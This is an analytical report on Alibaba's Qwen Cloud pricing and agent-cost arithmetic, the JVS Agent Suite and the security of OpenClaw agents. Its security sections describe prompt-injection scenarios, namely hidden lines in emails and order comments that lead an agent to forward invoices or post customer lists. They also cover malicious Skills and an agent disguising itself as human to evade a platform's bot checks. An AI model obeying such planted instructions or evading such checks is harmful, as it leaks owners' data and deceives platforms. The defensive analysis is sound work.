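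The instructions can go out of date too. The video Skill recommends Wan 2.6 models, while LiteLLM already lists Wan 3.0. The Skill states that its list is a snapshot and that the agent should consult the official list.

### Which models it carries

Qwen Cloud offers models for text, vision, images, video, speech and embedding, which converts text or images into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Most of the well-known models are Alibaba's own, including Qwen for text, Wan and HappyHorse for video, and Qwen-Image for images. The announcement abroad named only one outside supplier, DeepSeek. For the Chinese launch on 20 May, Liao counts more than 150 models, including GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

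The catalogues nevertheless look nearly identical. LiteLLM accepts the same list of models for both platforms. In early summer, Qwen Cloud's *AI token subscriptions* listed ten outside models for customers abroad: three each from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and one from MiniMax. *Token Plan Team Edition*, an unofficial page about the Chinese subscription, listed the same models except for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code. All four suppliers are Chinese, so a customer who also wants Claude or GPT needs a second platform.

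Singapore and Beijing differ more in their conditions of use than in their models. Qwen3.7-Max customers can make 600 requests and send one million tokens a minute in Singapore, compared with 30,000 requests and five million tokens in Beijing. Qwen Cloud's home page advertised a million free tokens per model at the launch, but Alibaba's current price list limits free quotas for its main text models to Beijing. The offer may have ended, or it may apply only to people who sign up through Qwen Cloud.

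### Prices from May to November

Alibaba cut the overseas price of its best model by 40 per cent in six months. The table combines dollar prices per million tokens with the yuan prices in Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*.

| Model | Input, Singapore | Output, Singapore | Input, Singapore (yuan) | Input, Beijing (yuan) | Extra cost in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max (May) | $2.50 | $7.50 | 18.74 | 12 | 56% |
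| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | $2.00 | $6.00 | 14.99 | 12 | 25% |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | $1.50 | $4.50 | 10.94 | 10 | 9% |

The Beijing price fell by only a sixth, so most of the reduction in Singapore came from narrowing the gap between the two. Customers did not always have to pay the Singapore price, because Alibaba sells Qwen3.7-Max at the Beijing price in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong under a "Global" setting, which allows computation in any region. The Singapore setting, called "International", presumably keeps computation outside mainland China. Part of the price difference may therefore be a charge for more control over where data goes, and that control has become much cheaper.

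Alibaba did not lower the price of the old models when it released new ones. A company that still uses Qwen3.7-Max in Singapore pays two-thirds more per token than it would for Qwen4-Max. A version of Qwen3.7-Max dated 8 June can also process images and video, at the same price as the text-only original.

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. Stan reports that on Work360, an internal Alibaba test, the average task cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The 25 per cent price cut alone would have lowered the cost to $3.32. If the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same, Qwen4-Max must also have used about half as many tokens. That saved more than the price cut, but the result comes from Alibaba's own test and may not carry over to other work.

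### Two prices for cached input

Accounts of Qwen3.7-Max disagree about the price of cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and can reuse. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives $0.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis publishes only a blended price of $1.60, which assumes seven cached tokens for every two new input tokens and one output token. If *c* is the cached price, then:

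(7*c* + 2 × 2.50 + 1 × 7.50) ÷ 10 = 1.60

This gives *c* = $0.50, twice the other figure.

Both are right, because Alibaba has two kinds of cache with different prices. Alibaba Cloud's model page lists 3.747 yuan for reading from the implicit cache in Singapore and 1.874 yuan for the explicit one, or about $0.50 and $0.25. A launch promotion also halved every price for a time, which added to the confusion. *Qwen3.7 Max*, a page from the reseller LLM Gateway, shows the implicit price cut from $0.50 to $0.25.

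The implicit cache works automatically. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the service charges 20 per cent of the normal price for that part, but Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* warns that this is not guaranteed. With the explicit cache, the developer marks the text to keep. Storing it costs 125 per cent of the normal price and each later use costs 10 per cent, so the first reuse recovers the surcharge. The stored text expires after five minutes without use. Both caches require at least 1,024 tokens.

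### Why long runs are expensive

Caching matters so much for agents because the harness sends the model the whole history again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds *k* tokens. The first request then contains *k* tokens, the second 2*k*, and the *n*th *nk*. The total input over *n* turns is:

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

Total input tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a run makes it about four times as expensive. On the office tasks of GDPval-AA, Qwen3.7-Max took 14 turns on average and its successor took 64. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 14-turn run uses 210,000 input tokens, which cost $0.53 at the price of Qwen3.7-Max. A 64-turn run uses 4.16 million, which cost $10.40 at the same price. The longer run has less than five times as many turns but costs about 20 times as much. Its history is only 128,000 tokens long by the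 end, and the rest of the cost comes from reading the same text again.

With caching, only the *k* new tokens in each turn cost the full price, for a total of *nk*. The remaining *kn*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 tokens come from the cache. The table assumes that the cache works every time and that explicit caching incurs storage charges only for the new text.

| Turns | Input tokens | No cache | Implicit cache | Explicit cache |
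|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 210,000 | $0.53 | $0.16 | $0.13 |
| 64 | 4,160,000 | $10.40 | $2.34 | $1.41 |

The explicit cache cuts the cost of the long run by 86 per cent. The cost still grows faster than the number of turns, because each turn adds a small charge for all the earlier text. Output costs little by comparison. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, 64 turns of output cost $0.24. Artificial Analysis puts Qwen3.7-Max's output price below the median for similar models but its input price above it, so the model's pricing is less attractive for agents than it first appears.

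Real runs will often cost more than the table shows. If the agent starts a test that takes ten minutes, the explicit cache expires before the test finishes. On the last of 64 turns, storing the 126,000 tokens of history again would cost $0.39, compared with $0.03 to read them from the cache. The cache also works only if the beginning of the text stays the same, and many harnesses summarise old messages or insert reminders during a run. Alibaba Cloud recommends the explicit cache for such agents because developers can pin the important parts.

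Shortening the history can still be worthwhile. If the harness sent at most the latest 32,000 tokens each turn, the 64-turn run would use about 1.8 million tokens and cost $4.52 without any cache. From the sixteenth turn on, every turn would cost the same. However, shortening the history could remove information the agent needs from an earlier turn.

Another option is a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus. Its list price in Singapore is about $0.40 per million input tokens, so the long run would cost $1.66 uncached. But that price applies only to requests of up to 256,000 tokens. Above that limit, Alibaba charges three times as much for every token in the request, including the first 256,000. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a turn would exceed the limit on turn 129, and the cost of a turn would jump from about 10 cents to 31 cents. The Max models' price per token does not rise with the length of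 the request.

These sums also put the free offers in proportion. Without caching, a million free tokens would run out on the agent's thirty-second turn.

### Subscriptions

Qwen Cloud introduced a subscription called the Token Plan for teams that want a predictable bill. A seat costs $30, $100 or $200 a month and includes 25,000, 100,000 or 250,000 credits, respectively. In Qwen Cloud's example, a typical request to Qwen3.6-Plus uses about 3.18 credits, with 83 per cent of its input read from the cache. The cheapest seat would cover nearly 7,900 such requests, at about 0.4 cents each. The same request would cost about 0.8 cents at Singapore list prices with the explicit cache discount, so a team that uses all the credits on the cheapest seat would pay about half as much.

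The plan's rules exclude much of the work agents are meant to do. Subscribers may use it only interactively, in tools such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, and may not connect it to automated scripts or the software behind an application. An agent that answers a shop's customers all night would need the pay-as-you-go service.

The terms also seem to have changed after the launch. Alibaba Cloud announced the service would continue at pay-as-you-go rates once a team had used up its credits. According to the later documentation, the service stops until the next month unless the team buys a shared package, which costs $700. Stopping the service protects the budget better, but it could interrupt an agent halfway through a job.

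### Cheaper tokens at night

On 23 June 2026 Alibaba began charging less for agent work at night in QoderWork and its other Qoder products. These products charge in credits, and each model has a multiplier that determines how fast it uses them. Between 22:00 and 08:00 Singapore time, the multiplier for Qwen3.7-Max fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a discount of 80 per cent, and the multiplier for Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.1 to 0.04.

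Such a discount suits agent work because nobody has to wait for the results. People want a chatbot to answer within seconds, but they can ask an agent at 18:00 to clean up spreadsheets or repair failing tests, schedule the job for 22:00 and read the results at breakfast. Alibaba has to own enough chips for the busiest hours and earns little from them when customers are asleep. Liao compares the scheme to the discounts that cloud companies have long given for night-time and low-priority computing.

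Alibaba's ordinary batch discount does not help agents in the same way. It halves the price of requests that can wait, but an agent cannot submit all its requests together because each one depends on the result of the last. Customers also cannot combine the batch discount with the cache discount, which is worth more on a long agent run.

The night price was partly a sales promotion. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max at Half Price* (2026) describes an earlier offer that ran from the day of the Singapore conference to 22 June. The night discount began the next day. From 25 June to 3 August, Qoder also halved the daytime rate, so moving a job to the night saved 60 per cent instead of 80.

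The cheap hours follow Asian time. In summer they ran from 07:00 to 17:00 on the American west coast, where Qoder (2026) advertised them as a discount for the working day. This makes sense for Alibaba if the same chips serve both regions, because American customers then use capacity that Asian customers leave idle.

The first time-of-day discount, on Qwen3.7-Max, ended on 30 September, but Qoder still offers Qwen3.8-Max at 60 per cent off during the same hours, with no end date. The discount applies to credits in Qoder's products and does not change the API prices above.

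Agents that run overnight at a fifth of the usual price can still waste time and money. If an agent stops at 22:10 to ask which of two files is current, it does no more work until morning. If it guesses wrong and carries on, the owner may pay for hours of useless work.

### The hackathon and the number of users

Alibaba Cloud also used the conference to recruit developers, with an online contest to build agents on Qwen Cloud. The contest had five tracks: agents with lasting memory, agents that produce videos, groups of cooperating agents, agents that automate work, and agents on physical devices. Individuals and teams of up to five could enter until 9 July. Entrants had to use Qwen Cloud's API, run the project on Alibaba Cloud, and submit their code, a slide deck and a video of no more than five minutes. They kept the rights to their work.

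Qwen Cloud advertised more than $70,000 in prizes, while NYU ITP's *CALL* (2026), a notice to students at New York University, listed $45,000, which counts only the cash. Each of the five track winners was to receive $7,000 in cash and a $3,000 voucher for Alibaba's cloud. Ten honourable mentions and ten blog posts would each earn $500 in cash and $500 in vouchers. The vouchers total $25,000, but they cost Alibaba less than their face value and bring the winners back as customers.

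Every participant could also claim a $40 coupon. At the list price of Qwen3.7-Max, this would cover the input for about 28 runs of 64 turns each with the explicit cache. Without the cache, it would cover fewer than four, so entrants who did not know about caching could have used up their coupons in an afternoon.

The hackathon was scheduled to announce its winners on 7 August. The contest page lists no winners and does not give the number of entries, so it is hard to tell whether the hackathon attracted many serious projects.

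Figures on the platform's use are almost as scarce. Around the launch, Alibaba claimed on Qwen Cloud's home page that it had more than a million "model users". The site had only just opened abroad, so the number probably includes people who already used Alibaba's models through Model Studio or the Chinese platform. Alibaba has not said how many of these users pay or how many requests come from agents.

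## The JVS Agent Suite and the security of OpenClaw

The JVS Agent Suite is Alibaba Cloud's version of OpenClaw for companies. It runs the open-source agent program on Alibaba's computers and adds tools for managing many agents at once. Companies may well want this help, because OpenClaw is most useful when it has wide access to files, accounts and chat programs. In early 2026, that access made it both very popular in China and fairly dangerous.

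### How OpenClaw works and how it spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). He moved it to an open-source foundation in mid-February 2026, around the time he joined OpenAI.

OpenClaw runs continuously, unlike a chatbot in a browser. Its owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and links it to a chat program. A component called the gateway then runs in the background and waits for messages. If the owner writes from a phone to move a meeting to Thursday, the gateway passes the request to the model, which changes the calendar and replies in the same chat. OpenClaw also retains information from earlier conversations and can start scheduled jobs by itself, so it may be sorting email overnight without supervision.

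Keeping an OpenClaw agent running all day costs money. Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy OpenClaw (Clawdbot) on Wuying Workspace* explains how to run the program on a rented cloud desktop. The desktop normally goes to sleep ten minutes after its user disconnects, and the agent may then stop answering messages, so owners who want it always available have to turn this feature off. The package includes enough credits for 500 hours on a four-core machine, which a desktop left on continuously would use up on the twenty-first day of the month. The model's tokens cost extra.

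OpenClaw's logo is a lobster, and Chinese users call running an agent "raising a lobster". The phrase went viral around February 2026. In early March, Tencent and Baidu, two of Alibaba's main rivals, held events to help people install the program, and crowds gathered outside their headquarters. Mac Minis, small Apple computers suited to running an agent continuously, sold out for a time in some cities. Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities announced subsidies of 2 to 10 million yuan to attract start-ups and open-source developers.

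Cheap Chinese models helped too. In Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026), Yang Fangxian, the founder of 53AI, estimates that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. That makes the foreign model about 64 times as expensive, well above the ten- or twentyfold difference in model prices that Hall reported in March. Yang's foreign model was probably unusually expensive or used more tokens.

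Many users still found running an agent expensive. Yuan Guoxing, a technology blogger quoted by Global Voices, said a basic cloud server rents for 50 to 200 yuan a month, while tokens for serious work cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day. At those prices, a week of tokens can cost more than a month of server rental. Cloud companies sell both, so they had good reason to encourage the craze.

### The security risks

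A user who lets OpenClaw tidy a mailbox also gives it the ability to delete everything in it. Global Voices describes the risk that unclear instructions can lead agents to delete emails and files in bulk or reveal business secrets in chats. It also reports that some anxious beginners paid to have the program removed.

Many owners also set up OpenClaw insecurely. Alibaba Cloud reports that numerous installations were reachable from the public internet with their API keys unprotected. These keys let software use a paid service in the owner's name. Huawei Cloud (2026) adds that OpenClaw stores model keys and access tokens for services such as Slack and GitHub in plain text files. An attacker who gets into the computer can therefore get into the owner's other accounts.

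In a prompt injection attack, attackers put instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a web page or an email, so they sometimes don't need to break in. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's request and the material it has looked up as one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. For example, if an office manager asks an agent to summarise the week's emails from suppliers, and one contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward recent invoices to another address, the agent may do so using the manager's account.

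Attackers can also use malicious Skills. OpenClaw users can install Skills from ClawHub, an online collection. A Skill contains both instructions and scripts, and an attacker can hide something harmful in either. Liao points out that the agent then acts under the user's identity, so other systems treat its actions as those of an authorised person. Alibaba Cloud's security team scanned a collection of Skills and called their security governance "virtually a vacuum" compared with that of established software repositories.

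Attackers have already used this method on a large scale. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes a campaign in which attackers published malicious Skills and tricked people into installing them. Antiy compares the method to "ClickFix", a fraud in which a fake error message or set-up instruction persuades people to run harmful code themselves. The campaign shows why a confirmation prompt before installation is weak protection, since the victims believed they needed the software.

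Alibaba has published one measurement of how easily attacks succeed. Its automated testing tool uses more than 300 attack samples and 12 types of prompt injection, and Alibaba Cloud reports a success rate of over 50 per cent against "models like DeepSeek". The company does not specify the model versions or define success, and it was advertising the tool, which a higher success rate makes look better. The figure also covers attacks on models, including attempts to bypass their safety rules, so it does not mean that half of all hostile emails would succeed against an OpenClaw agent.

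But even a much lower rate would matter for an agent that runs all day. If each hidden instruction had a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, an agent that encountered 100 of them would follow at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### Official warnings in March 2026

Chinese officials promoted OpenClaw but restricted its use in some state workplaces. At least four local governments offered support for its development, while state-owned companies and government agencies reportedly faced limits on running it on office computers, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches JVS Claw mobile app to capture China's agentic AI market*.

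The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database issued guidelines advising users to keep the software up to date, limit its exposure to the internet and vet Skills carefully, Caixin Global reports. The authorities also warned about hostile instructions on websites, and state-funded media tried to calm the excitement.

These warnings helped Alibaba's business. According to Global Voices, they led many users to switch to Chinese versions and hosted services, which seemed safer. Engineers at Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, cautioned in Caixin Global's report that moving OpenClaw to the cloud does not by itself remove the risks. A company still needs isolated networks, sandboxes and logs of what the agent did. Volcano Engine itself sells a hosted version of OpenClaw, which makes the caution more credible.

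Hosting can also make it harder to follow the official advice. Alibaba Cloud tells customers who run OpenClaw on its cloud desktops not to upgrade it themselves, because the company has adapted the software and a newer version might not work. When a serious flaw is reported, these customers depend on how quickly Alibaba fixes it. This is probably still safer for people who would never have installed the update.

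### From JVS Claw to the suite

Alibaba's Wuying team, which runs the company's cloud desktops, first developed JVS Claw as a phone app for people who cannot program. It reached app stores on 12 March, though Caixin gives its debut as 13 March. CnTechPost reported that each user in the closed test could create one agent for free and received 8,000 credits, valid for 14 days.

Alibaba opened JVS Claw to everyone on 25 March. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba expands AI reach with public launch of JVS Claw*, subscribers got their own cloud computer with 5 GB of file storage, and new users could try it free for seven days. The update let Alibaba improve the agent without rebuilding each customer's system, which avoids the upgrade problem on ordinary cloud desktops. It also added switches for third-party Skills. Alibaba said the service had a large number of active users but gave no figure.

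By the time of the Singapore conference, much of the suite was already in use or documented:

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| 12–13 March | JVS Claw app, by invitation |
| 25 March | JVS Claw open to everyone |
| By 25 March | Documentation for MobileClaw, an agent that operates Android |
| 23 April | JVS Crew |
| By 29 April | Prices for JVS Mobile |
| By 8 May | Instructions for managing JVS Claw agents in bulk |
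| 26 May | JVS Agent Suite announced, with JVS Claw Teams and JVS Mobile |

The "debut" in Singapore was therefore mostly a new name and an introduction to customers abroad, much like the launch of the Skills portal.

### JVS Claw Teams and JVS Crew

JVS Claw Teams is for companies that want to give agents to their staff. Alibaba Cloud says the product keeps the agents running in the cloud around the clock, distributes the company's Skills from one place, and manages security centrally.

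Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Management Center OpenAPI reference* (2026) shows how this probably works. It covers JVS Claw and doesn't mention Teams, but the functions match. An administrator can create agents, choose which models each may use, connect them to chat programs and limit how many credits each one spends. To distribute a Skill, the administrator uploads it and authorises it for particular machines. A single setting turns it off for the whole company, so if a Skill for customs forms starts entering the wrong tariff code, the company does not have to ask 200 employees to delete it.

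Alibaba's example of a company Skill is a daily sales report. Staff at an online retailer have to download figures from several shopping platforms before they can analyse them. In the example, an ordinary automation script collects the figures, and the agent decides when to run it and interprets the results. Alibaba Cloud's *Develop and use SKILLs in JVS Claw* warns that agents that click through the platforms' websites themselves are often inaccurate and slow, and use many tokens.

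The employee asks for the figures for a given date. The Skill specifies which tool the agent should call, and the tool starts the script and immediately returns a task number. The agent checks every five to ten seconds whether the task is complete. It then receives a structured list of each product's units sold and average price, and writes the analysis. This division of labour is sensible because the script does the repetitive part the same way every day, leaving the model only the part that needs judgement.

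The example installs the Skill in a less sensible way. The developer puts the files at a public web address, and the user tells the agent in chat to install them from there. Anyone who finds the address can read how the company's process works. An employee who can install a Skill by pasting a link can also install a malicious one, unless the company's settings prevent it. Central distribution protects a company only if the company also stops employees from installing Skills this way.

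All users in the example also run the script on one shared machine. Alibaba Cloud calls this a simplification and recommends a separate machine for each employee. This also matters for security, because a junior employee's agent could reach every shop if the shared machine were logged in to all of them.

JVS Crew, which Alibaba Cloud presented in Hangzhou as its enterprise product, seems to be a separate product and not an earlier name for Claw Teams. It is for companies that want to build agents into their own apps, online services or devices, according to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud* (2026). For example, a maker of accounting software could use Crew to put an agent inside its program, and Crew would keep each client's data separate and track the cost of each client's agent. The company could use Claw Teams to give agents to its own bookkeepers.

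The two products overlap in hosting and security, and Alibaba has not clearly explained how they differ. The Singapore announcement left out Crew, but Claw Teams does not appear to have replaced it. Alibaba Cloud still lists Crew, along with OpenClaw and Claude Code, as an agent tool that works with its token subscription for teams.

### JVS Mobile

JVS Mobile gives an agent a virtual Android phone that runs in Alibaba's data centre. Many services, particularly in China, work mainly through phone apps and offer no interface for outside software, but an agent can use them by tapping and typing on the virtual phone.

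Alibaba Cloud's *What is Cloud Phone MobileClaw?* (2026) describes the technology behind JVS Mobile, which appears to be MobileClaw's successor or new name, since both run on Alibaba's Cloud Phone service and offer the same two agents. The software gives the agent an image of the screen and Android's description of it, which lists each button and text field. The description helps the agent tap in the right place, and the image helps when an app's design has changed. Older test scripts often fail after a redesign because they refer to buttons by fixed identifiers.

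Alibaba Cloud's *Get started with JVS Mobile* (2026) describes two types of agent that customers can choose between. The Mobile Use Agent operates the phone directly from an instruction such as "Set the system to dark mode". The OpenClaw agent connects this ability to the rest of OpenClaw, so it can combine phone tasks with other Skills and take instructions through a chat program.

In one of Alibaba's examples, the agent logs in to a company's business system every morning at nine and sends a screenshot of the sales data to a DingTalk group. Alibaba does not list the steps, but they would be roughly as follows. The schedule starts the task, and the agent opens the business app. It finds the login fields, enters the stored account name and password, and checks the next screen to see whether the login worked. It then finds the sales page, waits for the figures to load and takes the screenshot.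 Next it opens DingTalk, finds the group and sends the image. Finally, it should check that the image has appeared in the right conversation.

The task can go wrong at almost any of these points. The business system might require a security code, show a notice that covers the figures, or still display yesterday's total. Two DingTalk groups might have similar names. JVS Mobile lists each task as running, completed or failed, and after a failure the user reads the reason and sends the instruction again. But if the agent posts yesterday's sales without detecting the error, the list will presumably show the task as completed.

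JVS Mobile was in public preview on 19 May, a week before its presentation in Singapore. Alibaba Cloud does not appear to have announced a general release since then. The company charged for the preview. Its *JVS Mobile billing* (2026) lists one phone with 1,000 credits at 119 yuan a month, and 60 phones with 40,000 credits at 8,920 yuan. The larger plan costs more per phone, about 149 yuan, because it supports video apps.

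A million tokens use 16 credits, and extra credits cost 0.05 yuan each, so a million tokens cost 0.80 yuan. That is one-fifteenth of the Beijing price for Qwen3.7-Max input, which suggests that JVS Mobile uses a smaller model. The price list includes a sample record in which opening WeChat and searching for a contact uses 50 credits, or about three million tokens. That number may be a placeholder, but if it is realistic, a similar task every morning would use 1,500 credits in 30 days, 50% more than the smaller plan includes.

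Alibaba also suggests a more questionable use, in which an agent greets five active fans a day on a social media app, with human-like pauses and emojis that help it avoid the platform's checks for automated accounts. In the same document, Alibaba Cloud calls MobileClaw a "neutral technical tool" and leaves it to users to obey each app's rules. It warns that mass registrations and automated purchases in flash sales could get an account suspended. A company whose agent pretends to be human to get past a platform's checks runs much the same risk.

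### Alibaba's defences

Alibaba offers safeguards against each of the main risks, though some are separate products that customers have to switch on and may have to pay for.

| Risk | Alibaba's answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Installation open to the internet | Cloud desktop whose service ports are closed to the internet | Orders from a stolen chat account |
| Damage to the user's own computer | Separate cloud desktop or phone | Damage to files and accounts the agent can reach |
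| Malicious Skills | Central distribution, on/off switches, scans | Harmful instructions that look ordinary |
| Hidden instructions | Checks on the model's input and output | Plausible requests that pass the checks |
| Excessive permissions | Agent ID Guard | Misuse of permissions the task needs |
| Leaked keys and data | Agent Firewall | Data sent through an approved service |

Isolation is the strongest of these. Each MobileClaw phone runs in its own container, a walled-off part of a server, and the user's real phone receives only a picture of the screen. If an agent deletes everything it can find in the container, the owner's laptop is unaffected. Wuying desktops do not expose their service ports to the internet, so outsiders cannot simply search for unprotected installations as they could when people ran OpenClaw at home. Someone who takes over an employee's chat account might still be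 able to give the agent orders.

Agent Security Center is meant to show a company which agents it has and what security problems they have. It scans servers without installing anything on them, lists each agent's Skills and MCP connections, and checks them against more than 2,500 known vulnerabilities. Its Agent ID Guard component limits each agent's permissions and can require a second approval before a risky step. Alibaba Cloud offered the centre as a public beta.

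Alibaba Cloud also claims "100% asset coverage" for Agent Security Center, which is hard to believe. The company's list of scanned services includes ordinary cloud servers, its container service and several agent-building platforms, but not the Wuying desktops and cloud phones on which the JVS products run. These may have their own protection through the "integrated security management" of Claw Teams. A customer should ask before assuming that Agent Security Center covers JVS agents.

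According to Alibaba Cloud's *Skills detection*, the scan for malicious Skills compares files with known threats, looks for passwords and keys left in the text, searches for hidden instructions, and uses a language model to assess what the whole Skill is meant to do. The last method is useful because a Skill can be harmful without containing any known malicious code. For example, a Skill for expense reports might send a copy of every receipt to an outside address "for backup". The scan may be unable to determine whether this is theft, because that depends on who owns the address.

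Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw integration guide* describes the company's plug-in for OpenClaw itself, which checks text before it reaches the model and again after the model answers. The plug-in can block an obvious attempt to override the agent's instructions, but it will have more trouble with a polite email asking for the latest price list, since real customers send those too.

Agent Firewall controls what agents send over the network. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent firewall* (2026), updated two days after the conference, describes rules that block certain websites and network ports. The firewall can also reassemble a Skill from network traffic, test it in a sandbox, and check outgoing traffic for keys or personal information. Alibaba Cloud says companies can also restrict which models their agents use. Customers with a firewall subscription can protect up to three agent environments at no extra charge,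 while pay-as-you-go customers pay extra.

A blocklist stops only the websites on it. An allowlist, which permits a few named sites and blocks everything else, is much safer for an agent with a narrow job. MobileClaw supports both. Alibaba Cloud's *AgentBay Security Whitepaper*, which covers the platform under MobileClaw, makes the customer responsible for setting rules for outgoing traffic. If nobody sets them, an agent in a well-built sandbox may still be able to contact any website.

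### When the agent holds the password

The sales report on DingTalk shows a risk that these defences do not remove. To do its job, the agent needs a login for the business system and an account on DingTalk. Suppose a customer's comment on an order contains a hidden instruction to post the full customer list in a different DingTalk group. The agent reads the comment while looking for the sales page and obeys.

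This attack leaves the isolation intact. The agent stays inside its cloud phone, uses a valid password and sends data to DingTalk, which the company has approved. The firewall might recognise the names and phone numbers as personal information, but software that searches text could miss them in a screenshot. A check on the model's input might catch the hidden instruction, depending on its wording. The business system's records would show a normal login at nine o'clock.

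The company could prevent most of the damage by giving the agent less access. If the agent used a separate account that could see only daily totals, it would have no customer list to post. A DingTalk webhook, which posts to a single group, would replace an account that can write to everyone. These permission limits work whatever the model does, but someone has to set up the restricted account, and many business systems probably don't offer a suitable one.

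Human approval suits a rare action, such as a payment, better than a daily screenshot, which an employee will soon approve without looking.

Broad personal assistants are harder to protect than this. People want one agent to read all their email, manage their calendar and book their hotels, so it needs access to all of them. An attacker who sends such an agent a single email might reach everything else. Hosting the agent on Alibaba's servers barely reduces this risk, because the valuable things are in the accounts, not on the computer.

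### The JVS products since May

No independent security test of the JVS products or public report of a serious incident involving them seems to have appeared by December 2026. The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because companies seldom publicise such failures and nobody knows how many companies use the products. Alibaba Cloud does not appear to have named any customers for Claw Teams or JVS Mobile.

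The closest thing to an outside assessment is of Agent Security Center, which Alibaba Cloud reports received full marks in four categories of a 2026 assessment of Chinese agent security products by IDC, a market research firm. That is a good sign for the technology, but the assessment was about detecting threats. A company also needs to know how often the product raises false alarms and whether it covers JVS agents.

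Alibaba has given its newer agent products other names. Its July announcement of the Agent-Native Cloud suite did not mention JVS. On 3 August the company introduced QwenWork, a workplace agent for individuals and businesses, as a public beta in China. It planned to build QwenWork into DingTalk, which more than 20 million organisations use (Alibaba, 2026). A company choosing an office agent from Alibaba could by then consider JVS Claw Teams, Wukong or QwenWork, and DingTalk's customers will probably encounter QwenWork first.

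QwenWork runs in a web browser or as a desktop program. The desktop version has direct access to the user's computer. This makes it easier to work with local files, but it removes the separation from the computer that was JVS Claw's main security advantage over an ordinary OpenClaw installation.

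## The programme to train 1,000 small businesses and students

Alibaba Cloud's training programme in Singapore combines access to the company's AI tools with workshops for small businesses, developers and students. It was due to start in June 2026 and run for one year. Alibaba Cloud's partners are Tech Talent Assembly (TTAB), an NTUC-affiliated association for technology workers, and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC).

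### Who provides what

Alibaba Cloud provides the tools. Participants can register for tokens to use Qwen and the video model Wan, according to Tech Edition's *Alibaba Cloud builds out Qwen for enterprise AI agents*. They can also choose a one-month subscription to the coding tool Qoder, with access to QoderWork, an agent that carries out jobs on the user's computer. Md Nur's *More than 1,000 SMEs and students in Singapore* describes Qoder as an alternative to the tokens, so participants may have to choose between them.

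The announcements do not give the number of tokens. This matters to anyone who wants to try an agent, because a single long run can use a million.

TTAB brings in union members. The programme also offers help to employers who apply for NTUC's Company Training Committee (CTC) schemes. In a CTC, managers and union representatives work out which skills a company's staff will need and plan the training.

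STT GDC contributes an online assessment. A company answers questions about its computing infrastructure and can then download a report on how ready it is for AI and what to do first. Alibaba Cloud and STT GDC organise the workshops with other local organisations.

Tech Talent Assembly (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud on 26 November 2025, before the conference. The memorandum covers workshops, technical bootcamps and courses.

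### The target and the first 200 places

Alibaba Cloud promises to train more than 1,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and students, but its partners give 1,000 as the maximum. In *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres Partners Alibaba Cloud and NTUC* (2026), STT GDC promises support for "up to 1,000 enterprises, developers and students", and NTUC (2026) also writes "up to 1,000". Both versions count companies and individuals together, so the partners could reach 1,000 with 900 small businesses and 100 students, or the other way round.

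The first stage, from June, was for up to 200 people. NTUC opened it to members of NTUC and TTAB, whereas Tech Edition refers to employees of "NTUC Union Companies". These groups overlap but differ, and NTUC's wording is probably more accurate. Either way, the first places did not go to students, or specifically to small businesses, since many union members work for large employers.

The partners planned to open the remaining places gradually to:

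- companies in the Digital Accelerator Programme, which Alibaba Cloud runs with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency
- SGTech, a technology trade association
- the Singapore Computer Society, a professional body
- the Digital Defenders Alliance Singapore
- Institutes of Higher Learning, which include universities and polytechnics

### A two-hour session

A registration page from Alibaba Cloud and its partners gives the schedule for one session at NTUC's headquarters. The session was scheduled to begin at 4 p.m. with ten minutes on the programme, NTUC's grant for companies and TTAB. This was to be followed by ten minutes for handing out licence codes and setting up the software, a 40-minute demonstration of Qoder, and 55 minutes for participants to work on a challenge themselves. The session was to end with a survey from STT GDC.

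That is enough time to get a tool running and try it on a small problem, but not to change how a business handles its orders or accounts. The agenda also has no separate item on security, which seems a significant omission because participants bring their own laptops and QoderWork can act directly on a user's computer.

By December 2026, about halfway through the programme's year, the partners do not appear to have published any results or figures for enrolment or completion. The registration page shows that they planned at least one session, but not how many people attended. It is also unclear how many of the later groups have been able to join.

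### "No jobless growth"

The programme is part of AI-Ready SG, which the union federation NTUC launched in February 2026. In NTUC's 2025 survey of 2,000 workers, one in five said job security was their main concern. According to NTUC (2026), AI-Ready SG has a two-year pilot that covers up to half the cost of members' subscriptions to eligible AI tools. It also includes separate courses for beginners, people whose jobs AI affects most, and technical staff.

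AI-Ready SG also supports companies that redesign jobs. A CTC Grant covers up to 70 per cent of the qualifying cost of such a project, including related training. NTUC expects more than 13,000 workers to benefit from these grants through higher wages, skills allowances or career plans.

Singapore's government, unions and employers usually work out labour policy together, an arrangement known as tripartism. In the Ministry of Manpower's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council*, the three sides announced a joint council to coordinate AI training and support for companies. By then, more than 4,000 workers had enrolled in AI-Ready SG courses.

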